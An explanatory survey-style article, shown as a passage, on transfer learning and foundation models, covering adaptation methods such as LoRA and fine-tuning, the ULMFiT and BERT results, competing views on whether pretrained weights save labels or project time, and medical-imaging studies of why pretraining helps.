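# Transfer learning in foundation models: when pretrained weights shorten the development of new systems

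## What transfer learning is and what foundation models promised

Transfer learning is the practice of using what a model learned on one task or dataset to improve its performance or speed up its learning on another. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data, usually without human labels, and then adapt to many tasks through transfer learning. Training a large network from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing. The main argument for foundation models has been that later projects can start from the trained network and avoid most of that training.

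*A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with musical instruments. Someone who plays the violin will usually learn the piano faster than a complete beginner, because playing the two instruments draws on some of the same knowledge. Knowing how to ride a bicycle doesn't help someone learn the piano. Earlier learning can even make performance on a new task worse, which researchers call negative transfer.

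### Weights, labels and pretraining

A neural network turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for "cat", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they hold what the network has learned. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes the standard way to set them. Developers collect pictures of cats and dogs and give each one a label, which is the correct answer. A training algorithm runs the pictures through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. In this example, developers use 80% of the pictures for training, another 10% (the validation set) to follow progress during training, and the last 10% (the test set) to calculate the final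 score. Because the network never trains on the validation and test pictures, developers can use them to check whether it can tell cats from dogs or has only memorised the training examples.

*Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes machine learning as usually starting from random weights, on isolated data and with no prior knowledge. A developer who has built a cat-and-dog classifier and now wants one for cats and horses would therefore start again from random weights, although both tasks involve finding the animal and recognising ears and noses. According to Hoppmann and Scholz, this can be a bad choice because the new task may have too few examples to learn from, or a full training run may take too much computing or time. Transfer learning instead starts the second run from the weights that the first run produced, since some of what they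 encode still applies.

That first run is pretraining. For a long time it needed labels that somebody had to pay for. Self-supervised pretraining avoids this cost by taking the labels from the data itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network predicting the missing word in "I like ___ sprouts" from the words around it. The missing word is the label, so any ordinary text can be used for training. Other networks learn in a similar way by predicting the next word of a passage.

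### Ways of adapting a pretrained model

Adaptation is any step that fits a pretrained model to a task, from writing a prompt to retraining all its weights. The methods differ mostly in which weights they change and what data they need.

With frozen features, developers leave the pretrained network unchanged. They run each input through it, take the output of one of its later layers, and train a small classifier to predict the task's labels from that output.

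Full fine-tuning continues training on the task's labelled data, usually after adding a new output layer, and allows every weight to change. The drawback is that each task produces a new set of weights as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, one set takes up 350 gigabytes.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a response to that problem. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the pretrained weights and training a small correction beside them. Take one of the network's weight matrices, W₀, with d rows and k columns. Ordinarily it turns an input x into W₀x. LoRA adds a second term:

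h = W₀x + BAx

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r (the rank) is much smaller than d or k. Only A and B train. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B with r = 4 hold 98,304 between them. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each task needs from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training ran 25% faster. Quality was on par with or better than full fine-tuning on the four language models they tried. After training, developers can add BA into W₀, so the finished model runs no slower than before. *BaLoRA* (2026), which describes a later variant, gives the same equation. LoRA saves storage, memory and training time, but it needs labelled examples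 just as full fine-tuning does.

Continued pretraining uses unlabelled data instead. Developers continue a pretrained model's self-supervised training on material from the field where they will use it, then fine-tune it. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) did this with RoBERTa, a language model already trained on 160 gigabytes of English text. They trained one version further with a single pass through 2.22 million computer science papers, then fine-tuned it on 1,688 labelled examples to classify why one paper cites another. Its F1 score (a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) was 75.4, compared with 63.0 without the continued pretraining. This was by far the largest gain in the study. On the other seven tasks, continued pretraining on text from the matching field added between 0 and 3.5 points.

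Prompting changes no weights. The user writes an instruction, often with a few solved examples, then adds the new case, and the model continues the text with an answer. It is the only one of these methods available when the provider gives access only to the model's outputs. It can also replace some labelling. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a well-chosen prompt can be as useful as around 100 training examples.

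### From ImageNet to BERT

Computer vision was the first field to adopt the reuse of weights. The weights came from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. The portion used for a 2013 contest held 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. *DeCAF* (2013) used the design of the network that had won the 2012 contest, and its release included the trained weights, so other groups could extract features without training a large network themselves.

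Sharif Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, then tested such features on tasks increasingly different from the one the network had learned. They took OverFeat, a public network trained on ImageNet, froze it, and fed 4,096 of its internal numbers per image to a simple linear classifier. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, this method reached 86.8% accuracy, against 80.7% for the best earlier system. On indoor scenes it reached 69.0%, against 64.0% for a system whose components took weeks to select and train. Both results depended on adding cropped and rotated copies of the images to the training set. Without the copies, the same features scored 74.7% and 58.4%, below the older systems.

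Language research lagged several years behind computer vision. Howard and Ruder (2018) reported in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* that developers by then rarely trained applied vision systems from scratch. Language researchers commonly reused pretrained word vectors, which affect only a model's first layer, and trained the rest from random weights, which took large datasets and days of computing. Earlier attempts to fine-tune whole language models had mostly produced disappointing results. Howard and Ruder attributed this to poor fine-tuning technique, which caused models to overfit small datasets and lose what they had learned in pretraining.

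The ULMFiT method has three steps. A language model first trains on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words, and then on text from the target task. Finally, it learns the task's labels. This last step unfreezes the layers one at a time from the top and makes smaller changes to the lower layers, to preserve the model's general knowledge. With 100 labelled film reviews from IMDb, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. On AG, a set of news articles sorted by topic, it matched one trained from scratch on twenty times as much labelled data.

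People usually quote a larger figure from the paper, a hundredfold saving. That figure comes from a different condition, in which ULMFiT was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled IMDb reviews. On AG, with 100,000 unlabelled articles, the saving was fiftyfold. A project gets the larger saving only if it already has plenty of unlabelled text of the right kind.

Google's BERT followed in October 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it mainly to fill in missing words, picking 15% of the word fragments in each passage as targets. The training text, about 3.3 billion words, came from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each new task, they added one output layer and fine-tuned the whole model. On GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT. Starting from the pretrained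 weights, anyone could reproduce any of the paper's results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rentable AI hardware.

Progress on GLUE was quick after that. Nangia and Bowman (2019) report in *Human vs. Muppet* that the best average score rose from 70.0 at the benchmark's launch to 83.9 in May 2019. Their human volunteers, given brief instructions and 20 examples per task, averaged 87.1. Because GPT was also pretrained, BERT's 7.7-point lead over it reflects a difference between two ways of pretraining, not the gain from pretraining over no pretraining.

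Bommasani and colleagues write that self-supervised language models were one subarea of language research before 2019 and the basis for the rest of it afterwards. Almost every leading system was by then adapted from one of a few models. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, call this the "BERT moment". Fine-tuning became the default, and language researchers largely stopped comparing their systems with models trained on the task alone. That was reasonable given the results, but it meant that fewer and fewer papers measured how much pretraining saved.

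### The 2021 definition and the promise

The term "foundation model" comes from a report by Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than 100 people centred on Stanford University. They define it as a model trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to a wide range of later tasks. They chose the word "foundation" partly because such a model is an unfinished base that needs adapting for most uses.

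They also argue that transfer learning makes foundation models possible, while "scale is what makes them powerful". Scale required faster hardware with more memory, the Transformer (a network design that makes good use of such hardware), and far more training data. Self-supervision helped with the data because it lets models learn from raw text without paid labelling. Vision researchers had been pretraining on labelled images for a decade, but the cost of labels limited how much pretraining could deliver.

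The report describes several benefits that developers could expect. Its chapter on language says that one model, slightly adapted with relatively little labelled data, greatly outperforms older systems built for a single task. On a school science exam, for example, the best system scored 73.1% in 2018, and an adapted foundation model scored 91.6% a year later. In medicine, the report notes, labelling data takes up experts' time, so a model that needs fewer labels is more valuable. The chapter on interaction suggests that developers could build sophisticated applications without collecting much data or training large models from scratch, and that even people with no machine-learning expertise could produce prototypes quickly.

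Better final accuracy, fewer labelled examples, and a shorter project from start to deployment are separate benefits, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. The ULMFiT experiments measured the reduction in labelled examples, and BERT's GLUE score measured accuracy. BERT's hour of fine-tuning saves time, but fine-tuning is only one step of a project, and neither paper timed a whole project.

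### The stages of a project

Building a working system takes a good deal more than training. A typical project runs through these stages, often with some going back and forth:

1. Defining the task, which means deciding what the system should predict, for whom, and how accurate it has to be.
2. Gathering data, including permission to use it.
3. Labelling, where people attach the right answers to examples.
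4. Training the model, or adapting a pretrained one.
5. Validation, where developers check the model on data it has not seen, preferably from the place where it will run.
6. Integration with the software, equipment and working habits already there.
7. Monitoring after release, in case performance slips as conditions change.

Bommasani and colleagues list the stages from the perspective of the foundation model's maker as data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment, with monitoring afterwards. They add that to a researcher, "adaptation" means creating a new model that performs a task, while to someone deploying a product it means creating a system, which may also need custom rules, filters for harmful output and checks against other sources of information. Pretrained weights most directly affect training and adaptation, and how much they shorten the whole process depends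 on how long the other stages take.

### How to measure the saving

Whether pretraining helps depends on what would have happened without it. Experimenters have two main ways of finding this out, and they measure different things.

A matched from-scratch run trains the same network on the same task data, starting from random weights, so the gap between its result and the pretrained model's is the effect of pretraining. Keeping everything else equal takes some care in practice. On the full IMDb data, Howard and Ruder report an error rate of 5.00% for ULMFiT and 5.63% for a version without the Wikipedia pretraining. Elsewhere in the same paper, a classifier trained from scratch has an error rate of 9.93%. The 5.63% version probably did better because it was still trained on language modelling with the reviews themselves before any training on labels. Pretraining therefore removed either 0.6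 percentage points of error or nearly five, depending on which run counts as "scratch".

A tuned task-specific baseline is the best model that developers can build from the task's own data alone. Xu and colleagues describe the work as developing a suitable model, tuning its settings, and training it, all without outside data. The network need not resemble the pretrained one and is often much smaller. This is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to use a foundation model at all. A very large network may do badly when trained from random weights on a few thousand examples simply because it is too large for them. The pretrained version would then easily beat its matched run but could still lose to a small model that suits the data. Xu and colleagues found that many papers on foundation models for specialised fields made neither comparison properly and tested their models only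 against other foundation models.

Both comparisons give more information when experimenters repeat them with different amounts of labelled data. They can then plot performance against the number of labelled examples, with one line for the pretrained model and one for its rival. This plot is called a label-efficiency curve. The vertical gap between the lines is the accuracy gained for a given number of labels, and the horizontal gap is the number of labels saved for a given accuracy. When the rival is a model trained from scratch, researchers call the horizontal gap effective data transferred, meaning the extra task data that model would need to match the pretrained one. For ULMFiT with 100 labelled film reviews and no additional unlabelled text, it is about 900 reviews. The gap may be quite different at 10,000 labels.

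Accuracy can mislead when one answer is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time. Medical studies therefore often report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two ill patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The ill patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

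## Five views on what reused weights save

Researchers who followed up the 2021 promise disagree about how much of it came true. Some of the disagreement is about results, and some arises because people measure different savings in different fields, so two groups can sound opposed when both are right. Most of the arguments fall under five views.

### Reuse saves labels and effort in most fields

Bommasani and colleagues take the broadest view. They assume that many tasks draw on the same knowledge, so it needs to be learned only once. They call the resulting reliance on a few models "homogenization". An improvement to the base model can benefit every system built on it. They expect the largest gains where data for the task are scarce, such as in healthcare, law and education. But they also acknowledge that every adapted model inherits the flaws of its base.

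Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, argue that reusing pretrained weights mainly saves hospitals money. The team, from Stanford and the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, took a public model trained on Stanford patients' diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, stored as standard codes, and adapted it to patients in Toronto and Boston. They say a separate model for every prediction is expensive, and a new foundation model costs even more because it takes heavy computing and more patient records than most researchers can get. If one hospital shares its weights, the others can avoid most of that expense. Those hospitals also need fewer labels for each new task, which Guo and colleagues say lowers labelling costs and speeds up the deployment of new applications. The researchers measured the reduction in labels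 but inferred the faster deployment, since they timed only training runs, not whole projects.

Robot researchers are instead short of training demonstrations, in which a person usually steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the movements. Nobody can download these in bulk from the web, and some of the large collections took years to gather. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) pretrained models on demonstrations of hundreds of tasks. They hypothesised that a pretrained robot would learn a new task from fewer demonstrations, perform it better, and cope better when conditions changed. They tested each hypothesis against a model trained from scratch on the single task, and concluded in favour of pretraining. They allow that a developer with plenty of demonstrations of the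 new task might manage with less pretraining.

If this view is right, the pretrained model should perform better than the model it is compared with in most fields when both are given the same number of labels, and the gap should be widest where labels are fewest.

### The pretraining data must come from the same field

Since DeCAF, vision researchers had reused weights trained on everyday photographs, but builders of models for retinal scans and pathology slides pretrained on images from their own specialities. The reasoning is that a network learns to detect whatever helps with its training task, so its features may lack details that made no difference in pretraining, however many images were used.

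Medical images differ from photographs in ways that could matter for transfer learning. De Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Foundation models for radiology*, a position paper for AI for Health Imaging (AI4HI), a network of five EU-funded research consortia. Clinics standardise their scans, so one patient's scan looks much like another's, while photographs vary enormously. A tumour or a bleed usually fills only a small part of the picture. Many scans are also three-dimensional, and treating them as flat images loses context. The paper gives these differences as reasons why medical foundation models are hard to train, but they are also reasons to doubt that features learned from photographs of cats and cars will help a model find a small tumour in a liver.

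The same argument applies to text. Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, point out that hospital notes have their own grammar, abbreviations and layout. They found that roughly half of the clinical language models they reviewed had never been tested on clinical text, which they call alarming. They also reported that general-purpose language models at the time tended to do worse than clinical ones on specialised tasks, but left open whether hospitals would still need clinical models as the general ones improved.

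A milder version of the view is that developers can start from general weights and then continue pretraining on data from the right field. Gururangan and colleagues did this with computer science papers. Guo and colleagues did it with each hospital's own records, and the predictions improved.

The weak point of this view is deciding what counts as the same field. De Almeida and colleagues cite a later test of RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images that was trained on data from a diverse Western population. On an Asian population, it had no advantage over models pretrained on ordinary photographs. Perhaps the new population fell outside the model's field, which would make the view stricter than its holders intend. Or perhaps pretraining on photographs was already good enough for this task, which would count against the view.

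If this view is right, pretraining should help more when the pretraining and target datasets are more similar. Pretraining on a modest dataset from the target field should also help more than pretraining on a much larger general one.

### A tuned model trained on the task alone does as well

Xu and colleagues accept that pretraining has succeeded in language and ordinary photographs, but they doubt its advantage in specialised fields. They examined genomics, satellite imaging and time series (forecasting a quantity, such as electricity demand, from its past values). They conclude that these fields have not had their "BERT moment", because simple models trained only on the task still match or beat the foundation models. They chose fields that already had several large foundation models and a standard set of tests, which makes it harder to argue that nobody had given pretraining a fair try.

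They argue in part that a small model trained on the task alone is usually much cheaper to set up and run, so a developer should choose a foundation model only if it performs better.

They also offer an explanation for why so many papers reported success. Developers in specialised fields often "lift and shift", a phrase Xu and colleagues borrow from earlier work. These developers take a network design that worked for language or photographs, alter it slightly and pretrain it on the new field's data. If the resulting model does well, they can't tell whether pretraining is the reason unless they also look for a design that suits the field. Few papers did this, and Xu and colleagues call the habit of testing foundation models only against one another a "comparison echo chamber".

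Xu and colleagues used an automated search to adjust the designs of their small models for genomics and satellite images, because adjusting them by hand for dozens of tasks would have taken too long. They therefore treat their results as a minimum and think an expert with enough time could do better. They cite similar scepticism from Kedzierska and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that a model trained on the data at hand could outperform pretrained ones in single-cell biology, the study of which genes are active in individual cells.

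Xu and colleagues describe how things stood in 2024. They write that the benefits "have yet to be realized", which leaves open the possibility that a better foundation model could change the result. Benchmark tasks also have a fixed amount of training data, so a tie on the full set doesn't show how the models would compare with a tenth of the labels. The view does imply that a pretrained model's lead should shrink or disappear once someone properly tunes the competing model.

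### Labelling and training are not the slow part

Suppose pretrained weights halve the time needed for labelling and training. If those stages took two months of a ten-month project, the project now takes nine. Getting permission to use the data, validating the model and fitting it into the hospital's software take as long as before.

Wornow and colleagues come closest to this view, although they don't argue that labelling is quick. They complain that hardly anyone has checked whether clinical foundation models save a health system anything. They reviewed 84 models for health records, leaving out images; 50 handled clinical text and 34 handled mainly coded records. They listed six benefits that such models should bring: more accurate predictions, less labelling, simpler and cheaper deployment, new abilities, better use of mixed data, and easier ways for people to work with the model. They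 then checked which of these the original papers had tested. Almost all had tested accuracy. Evidence of label savings was fairly good for the coded-record models but thin for the clinical text models, and there was little evidence of any kind for the other four benefits.

They also argue that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness. Finding names and drugs in 2,000 discharge notes from one hospital does not show that a model should be used across a whole health system to identify patients at risk of suicide. Standard scores are calculated as if staff could act on every prediction, but a nursing team may have time for only a handful a day. Few groups had released the weights of their coded-record models, partly because of privacy, so hospitals couldn't save anything by reusing most of these models.

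Wornow and colleagues propose that researchers measure the savings directly, by reporting the hours or dollars of annotation that a model saves, or the staff time saved by building on it instead of starting from scratch. They concede that staff time would probably be the hardest to measure, since it requires cooperation from a hospital's business, clinical and IT departments. Four of them (Fries, Steinberg, Fleming and Shah) later co-wrote the study of shared weights in Toronto and Boston, which tested label savings but did not measure staff time.

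The AI4HI network agrees with the optimists in part. De Almeida and colleagues call annotation one of the bottlenecks in building clinical models and say foundation models ease it. But they consider validation and continuous learning just as essential for clinics as the model itself, because performance can slip when a hospital changes its scanners or software, or when its mix of patients changes. They want groups of hospitals to share that work.

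They add that rigorous validation takes large annotated datasets with a balanced mix of patients, which are often unavailable for cost, legal or ethical reasons. Some of the labeling that pretraining saves in training may therefore still be needed for validation. Guo and colleagues, for example, drastically cut the number of training examples in their experiments but kept the validation and test sets at full size, because they assumed hospitals would have more data for evaluation. Reuse can also add work. Stanford's model accepts only records in a particular standard format, and Guo and colleagues say that developers need to agree on minimal requirements to limit the cost of conversion.

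The view is right if studies that time whole projects find that reducing labelling barely changes the total time. Almost nobody had run such a study when Wornow and colleagues wrote their paper.

### General models make adapting the weights less important

Another group of developers has stopped changing weights. They argue that the best language models already contain enough knowledge for most jobs, so a team gets better results by improving the instructions, examples and documents in the prompt.

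*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) explains why the company Manus builds its AI agent by prompting existing models rather than training its own. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a job over many steps. In the days of BERT, Ji recalls, each round of fine-tuning and evaluation often took weeks. Ji's previous startup trained its own models, and GPT-3 and Flan-T5 made them irrelevant "overnight". Manus can release an improvement in hours by changing the prompt, and it can switch to a better model when one appears. Prompting also took plenty of effort, and the team rebuilt its system four times.

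Many other teams have made the same choice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or in pilot. They report that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without tuning any weights. Developers preferred prompting because it needs fewer examples and is less likely to break when the provider upgrades the model. But some teams had fitted their prompts and tests so closely to one model that a newer one broke the system, and they had to keep the old one running. The study is good evidence of what developers do, but it didn't test whether fine-tuning would have been more accurate.

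*Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) adds that collecting a large, representative dataset for fine-tuning is often the hardest bottleneck, which is another reason to prompt. On this account, prompting helps because it removes most of the labelling, which contradicts the idea that labelling is not the slow part.

OpenAI has acted on a similar judgement. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and remaining active customers can no longer start training jobs from 6 January 2027. The page gives no reason, but Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Tessl, which published the article on its blog, sells tools for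 the systems around a model and so has an interest in the trend. Sawers also reports the view of Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, that a few companies with specialist teams are training models more than ever while everybody else works on prompts, tools and tests.

OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide says that prompting may be all a developer needs, but that fine-tuning can use more examples than fit in a prompt, allows shorter and cheaper prompts, and can make a small, fast model good at one job. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) adds that prompting is sensitive to wording and can be less stable than fine-tuning.

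People who hold this view mostly build language software, and the view is hard to extend much beyond that. When Wornow and colleagues wrote, there was no accepted way to prompt a model of coded health records. The view implies that a prompted general model should usually match a fine-tuned one on tasks that a person can describe in words.

### Where the views are compatible

The first two views overlap more than they seem to, because both rest on tests within a single field. Guo and colleagues reused a model pretrained on health records for other work with health records, and the Toyota team pretrained on robot demonstrations and tested on robots. Both argue for reuse in general terms, but their results don't show whether it works across fields.

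The Toyota results are also compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. The Toyota team compared pretrained models with matched models trained from scratch, while Xu and colleagues used tuned task-specific baselines. A pretrained model can outperform a matched from-scratch model without outperforming a tuned task-specific one.

Someone can accept any result on accuracy or labels and still doubt that reused weights shorten projects. For example, a hospital could need a hundredth of the labels and still open its new system no earlier.

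Prompting is the extreme case of the broad promise, because the developer reuses all the weights and trains none. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting and fine-tuning as methods that "compose rather than compete", because a fine-tuned model still needs a prompt. A team can write down what the system has to do, test both methods against that, and switch whenever cost or quality changes. The paper also distinguishes prompting, which searches among the things a model can already do, from fine-tuning, which changes what it can do.

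### Six questions that separate them

Some disagreements remain, and experiments could settle most of them.

1. Does pretraining beat a well-tuned model trained only on the task? Regular wins in specialised fields would favour Bommasani and colleagues. Ties and losses would favour Xu and colleagues.
2. Does the advantage shrink as labelled data grows? A lead that lasts with plentiful labels would support the broad view. If it fades, reuse is mainly a remedy for scarce labels, and a tuned small model becomes the sensible choice once a project has enough of them.
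3. Must the pretraining data resemble the new task? The builders of retinal and pathology models need their weights to beat those from photographs, including on patients from new places. If photographs do equally well, specialised pretraining is wasted effort.
4. Does the saving hold for tasks absent from pretraining? The Toyota team expects that it does. If new tasks need as many examples as before, reuse helps only with variations on what the model has already practised.
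5. Does a general model need further training at all? If prompting matches fine-tuning on the same tests, Ji and OpenAI are right to leave the weights alone. A consistent gap in favour of fine-tuned models would mean that developers are giving up accuracy for convenience.
6. Does needing less data shorten the whole project? Guo and colleagues expect faster deployment. If timed projects take about as long with pretrained weights as without them, the bottleneck lies in the stages that de Almeida and colleagues worry about, such as validation.

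## Why pretrained weights can help a new task

Full fine-tuning differs from a matched from-scratch run only in the initial values of the weights. Researchers have proposed three reasons why better initial values help. Depending on which reason applies, a project may need fewer labeled examples or may mostly save computing time.

### Three mechanisms and how to tell them apart

The traditional explanation is feature reuse. The early layers of an image network learn to detect edges and textures, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. If a new task needs the same detectors, the network doesn't have to learn them again from the new task's labels.

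Another explanation is that pretrained weights are a suitable size, which can speed up training even if they encode nothing useful. If a signal passes through 50 layers and each one shrinks it by 10%, about half a percent of it is left at the end. If each layer enlarges it by 10%, it ends up more than a hundred times stronger. Training goes badly in both cases. Developers therefore choose the spread of their random starting weights carefully and add layers that rescale the signal, but pretraining may still find a better spread for each layer.

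Finally, the pretrained weights may already be near a good solution for the new task. Many different settings of the weights give a low loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and which one training reaches depends on where it starts. This explanation overlaps with feature reuse, since useful features are part of what makes a starting point good, but it also implies that networks fine-tuned from the same weights should end up close together.

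Experimenters separate the mechanisms by removing one ingredient at a time:

- They draw random starting weights with the same average and spread as each pretrained layer. This keeps the scale and destroys the features.
- They copy only some of the pretrained layers and start the rest from random weights, to find out where the useful features are.
- They scramble the new task's images until no edges or shapes are left for the pretrained features to detect.
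- They fine-tune two copies from the same weights, then test networks whose weights lie between the two results. If these also work well, both copies ended up in the same region.

### Transfusion

By 2019, builders of medical imaging systems routinely started from ImageNet weights, though little research had examined whether this helped. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared starting from ImageNet weights with starting from random ones on two tasks. One was to detect diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) serious enough to need a specialist, with about 250,000 retinal photographs for training. The other was to detect five conditions in CheXpert, a public set of about 223,000 chest X-rays.

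They tested two standard ImageNet designs, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, each with about 23 million weights. They also built four simpler networks with 1.1 to 8.5 million weights each. All six were convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors called filters across the image.

On the retinal photographs, ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.967 when it started from ImageNet weights and 0.964 when it started from random ones. The small networks scored between 0.957 and 0.962, and pretraining changed their scores by at most 0.001. The smallest, with about a twentieth as many weights as ResNet-50, came within 0.01 of the pretrained ResNet-50's score. On the chest X-rays, the effect depended on the condition. Pretraining raised the score for edema (fluid in the lungs) in all five networks tested, but lowered it for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) in four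 of the five.

Both tasks had far more labelled images than most medical projects can collect, so Raghu and colleagues repeated the retinal test with less data. With 5,000 photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 0.922 to 0.946. The two small networks they tried both scored 0.936 when trained from random weights, and pretraining added at most 0.003. They concluded that pretraining mainly helps networks that are too large for the data. That explains much of ResNet-50's gain, but the pretrained ResNet-50 still scored higher than any other network with this little data. With 50,000 photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score by only 0.004.

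To find out why pretraining made training faster, the team drew random weights for each layer from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the pretrained layer, a method called "Mean Var". ResNet-50 then trained faster than from ordinary random weights on the retinal photographs and on four of the five chest conditions. It also gained some accuracy. With 10,000 retinal photographs, it scored 0.944, compared with 0.933 from ordinary random weights and 0.948 from the pretrained weights. About three-quarters of the accuracy gain from pretraining in this test therefore came from the scale of the weights.

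Raghu and colleagues copied the first pretrained layer into a ResNet-50, then the first layer and the next block of layers, and so on up to the whole network. Each time, they started the remaining layers from random weights and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUROC of 0.91. Copying more layers saved more steps, but adding the first layer saved more than adding any later block.

Even that layer could be replaced with Gabor filters, which are striped patterns generated from a formula that respond to edges at particular angles. The network did as well with them as with the pretrained first layer. In another variant, the team kept the lower pretrained layers, halved the width of the rest and started those from random weights. This slimmer network matched full transfer in accuracy and speed.

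### Scrambled images

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on X-rays from CheXpert and on photographs, clip art and quick line drawings from DomainNet. Pretraining improved accuracy most on the photographs, as feature reuse would imply, but it also helped on the drawings and X-rays.

The researchers then cut each DomainNet picture into square blocks and shuffled them. Large blocks preserve some shapes, while single-pixel blocks preserve only the overall mix of colours. As the blocks shrank, pretraining's relative advantage in accuracy shrank on the photographs and clip art. It did not shrink steadily on the drawings, where something other than visual features must have been helping. Training speed from pretrained weights stayed fairly stable as the blocks shrank, while training speed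 from random weights dropped sharply.

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the gain in training speed is largely independent of feature reuse, which agrees with the Mean Var result. Pretrained weights can therefore make training much shorter even when a project still needs nearly as many labels as it would without them.

### Later tests with smaller datasets and newer networks

The two studies suggested that features matter less than people had assumed. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues, 2022) showed that this holds only in some conditions. The study tested four networks on five medical datasets of very different sizes. Two of the networks were vision transformers, which apply the Transformer design to patches of an image. Each network started from ordinary random weights, random weights with the statistics of the pretrained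 weights, or the full pretrained weights.

The table gives the scores for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. The measures differ between datasets, but a higher score is always better.

| Dataset (images) | ResNet-50: random | Statistics only | Full weights | DeiT-S: random | Statistics only | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS, retinal photographs (3,662) | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
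| DDSM, mammograms (10,239) | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| ISIC, skin lesions (25,331) | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays (224,316) | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| PatchCamelyon, lymph node tissue (327,680) | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

For ResNet-50 on the two largest datasets, the results agree with *Transfusion*. Pretraining adds little, and on the tissue images nearly all of the gain comes from the statistics. On the three smaller datasets, the gains are larger and come mostly from the features. On skin lesions, the statistics alone made ResNet-50 worse.

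DeiT-S, a vision transformer, depends on the pretrained features on every dataset tested. Matsoukas and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Convolutional networks have that assumption, but a vision transformer has to learn it from data, and even the largest public medical datasets may be too small. They found that the reused features were concentrated in DeiT's early layers, and that transferring its first five blocks worked about as well as transferring all twelve.

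The measured benefit of pretraining also depends on the baseline. On the retinal photographs, the pretrained DeiT-S beats its matched run by 0.21, but it beats a ResNet-50 trained from random weights by only 0.049.

Researchers have repeated the statistics test on networks pretrained on artificial data, with mixed results. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) reports that copying only each weight matrix's mean and standard deviation gave a large share of the benefit. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes a stricter test that shuffles the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. Shuffling removed much of the gain on two of the tasks, including addition. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), shuffled weights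 kept some advantage over ordinary random ones but fell far short of the almost perfect accuracy of the intact weights.

*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) notes that weights often grow during pretraining, and that larger weights can produce larger training steps at the same settings. Fine-tuning may then look faster for reasons unrelated to knowledge gained in pretraining. Studies of transfer therefore need a control with weights of the same size, which many comparisons lack.

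### Starting near good solutions

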